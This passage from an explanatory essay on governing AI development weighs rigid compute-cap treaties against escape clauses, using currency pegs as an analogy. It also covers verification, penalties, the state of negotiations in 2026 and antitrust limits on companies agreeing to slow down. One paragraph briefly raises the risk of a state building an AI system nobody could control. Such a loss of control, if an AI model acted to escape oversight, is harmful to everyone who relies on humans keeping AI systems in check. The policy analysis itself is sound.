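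Exchange rates are public, but a state might hide a data centre or a training run. A state that cheats undetected avoids the consequences of leaving openly, so unless inspections are good, a rigid rule would mainly bind the states that obey it. That weakens the case for rigidity. But secrecy also makes false accusations easier, and a government that wanted to leave could exaggerate its evidence that others had cheated. If such excuses were common enough, a rigid rule would do less harm than an escape clause, as in the earlier break-even calculation. An escape clause should therefore require evidence that outsiders can examine.

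Currency markets price the chance that a peg will fail, which gives some warning, though sterling's forward rates gave little in 1992. These markets also let speculators profit from attacks that drain the reserves defending the peg. An AI agreement would have no such market, so a rigid rule might face fewer sudden attacks. But without daily prices, problems could build up unseen until a state left, which makes regular reviews more important.

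Experts also disagree about how much computing power is dangerous, and the amount changes as research continues. A government can keep a parity of 7.80 for decades, but a cap of 10²⁴ operations would allow more capable models each year as algorithms improved. This is a strong reason not to fix the cap permanently, but a weaker one for letting a single state change it, because that state could present its own ambitions as a technical adjustment.

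The best argument for having no exit is that the harm from using one might be irreversible. Argentina's economy recovered after the peg broke, and Britain restored the old gold price after 24 years of paper money. If a state used a suspension to build an AI system that nobody could control, returning to the cap later would not undo the harm. Even if the system were controllable, its developer could secretly keep a copy. On this view, a state should accept many years of unnecessary restraint to avoid a single mistaken exit. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence must not be built even once under present conditions.

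Ordinary penalties may also be too weak. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A penalty makes such a promise believable only if it outweighs the gain from breaking the promise, and that gain could be enormous. AI might also make a country so rich that a fine that seems large today would hardly matter. Penalties for breaking a compute cap would have the same problems. If no penalty is large enough, the only way to restrain a state is to make a breach physically difficult.

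But a rival that secretly built a dangerous system while others obeyed the rules could also do irreversible harm. No treaty could fully prevent a state with its own chip factories from leaving. An agreement with no end might also deny people medicines or other benefits long after researchers had made AI safe. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a strong reason to keep the ban on dangerous training during a dispute, but a much weaker reason to stop a state from demanding inspections or preparing to respond. The suspension clause described above would allow a state to do both.

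### The position in late 2026

In July 2026 Finke described efforts towards an international agreement as "still in very early stages". Scher and colleagues had acknowledged the year before that governments lacked the political will for their treaty, and proposed smaller steps towards it. Even on the narrower subject of autonomous weapons, it was only in November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, that governments agreed to start developing international rules, according to "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). They left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

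Antitrust law is an obstacle to companies agreeing among themselves to slow down AI development. It generally forbids competitors to agree to limit output, and a joint promise to delay more capable models could look like such an agreement. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's SpaceX. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown ("Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown", Associated Press, September 2026).

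Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on the question in "AI & Antitrust" (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

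A firm agreement between companies, with automatic penalties, would restrain them more than a vague statement of support, but it would also look more like a cartel and so increase this legal risk. Companies can make promises separately, as Anthropic did in 2023, but each can drop its promise if competitors do not follow. A law or treaty could bind them all without requiring them to agree with one another.
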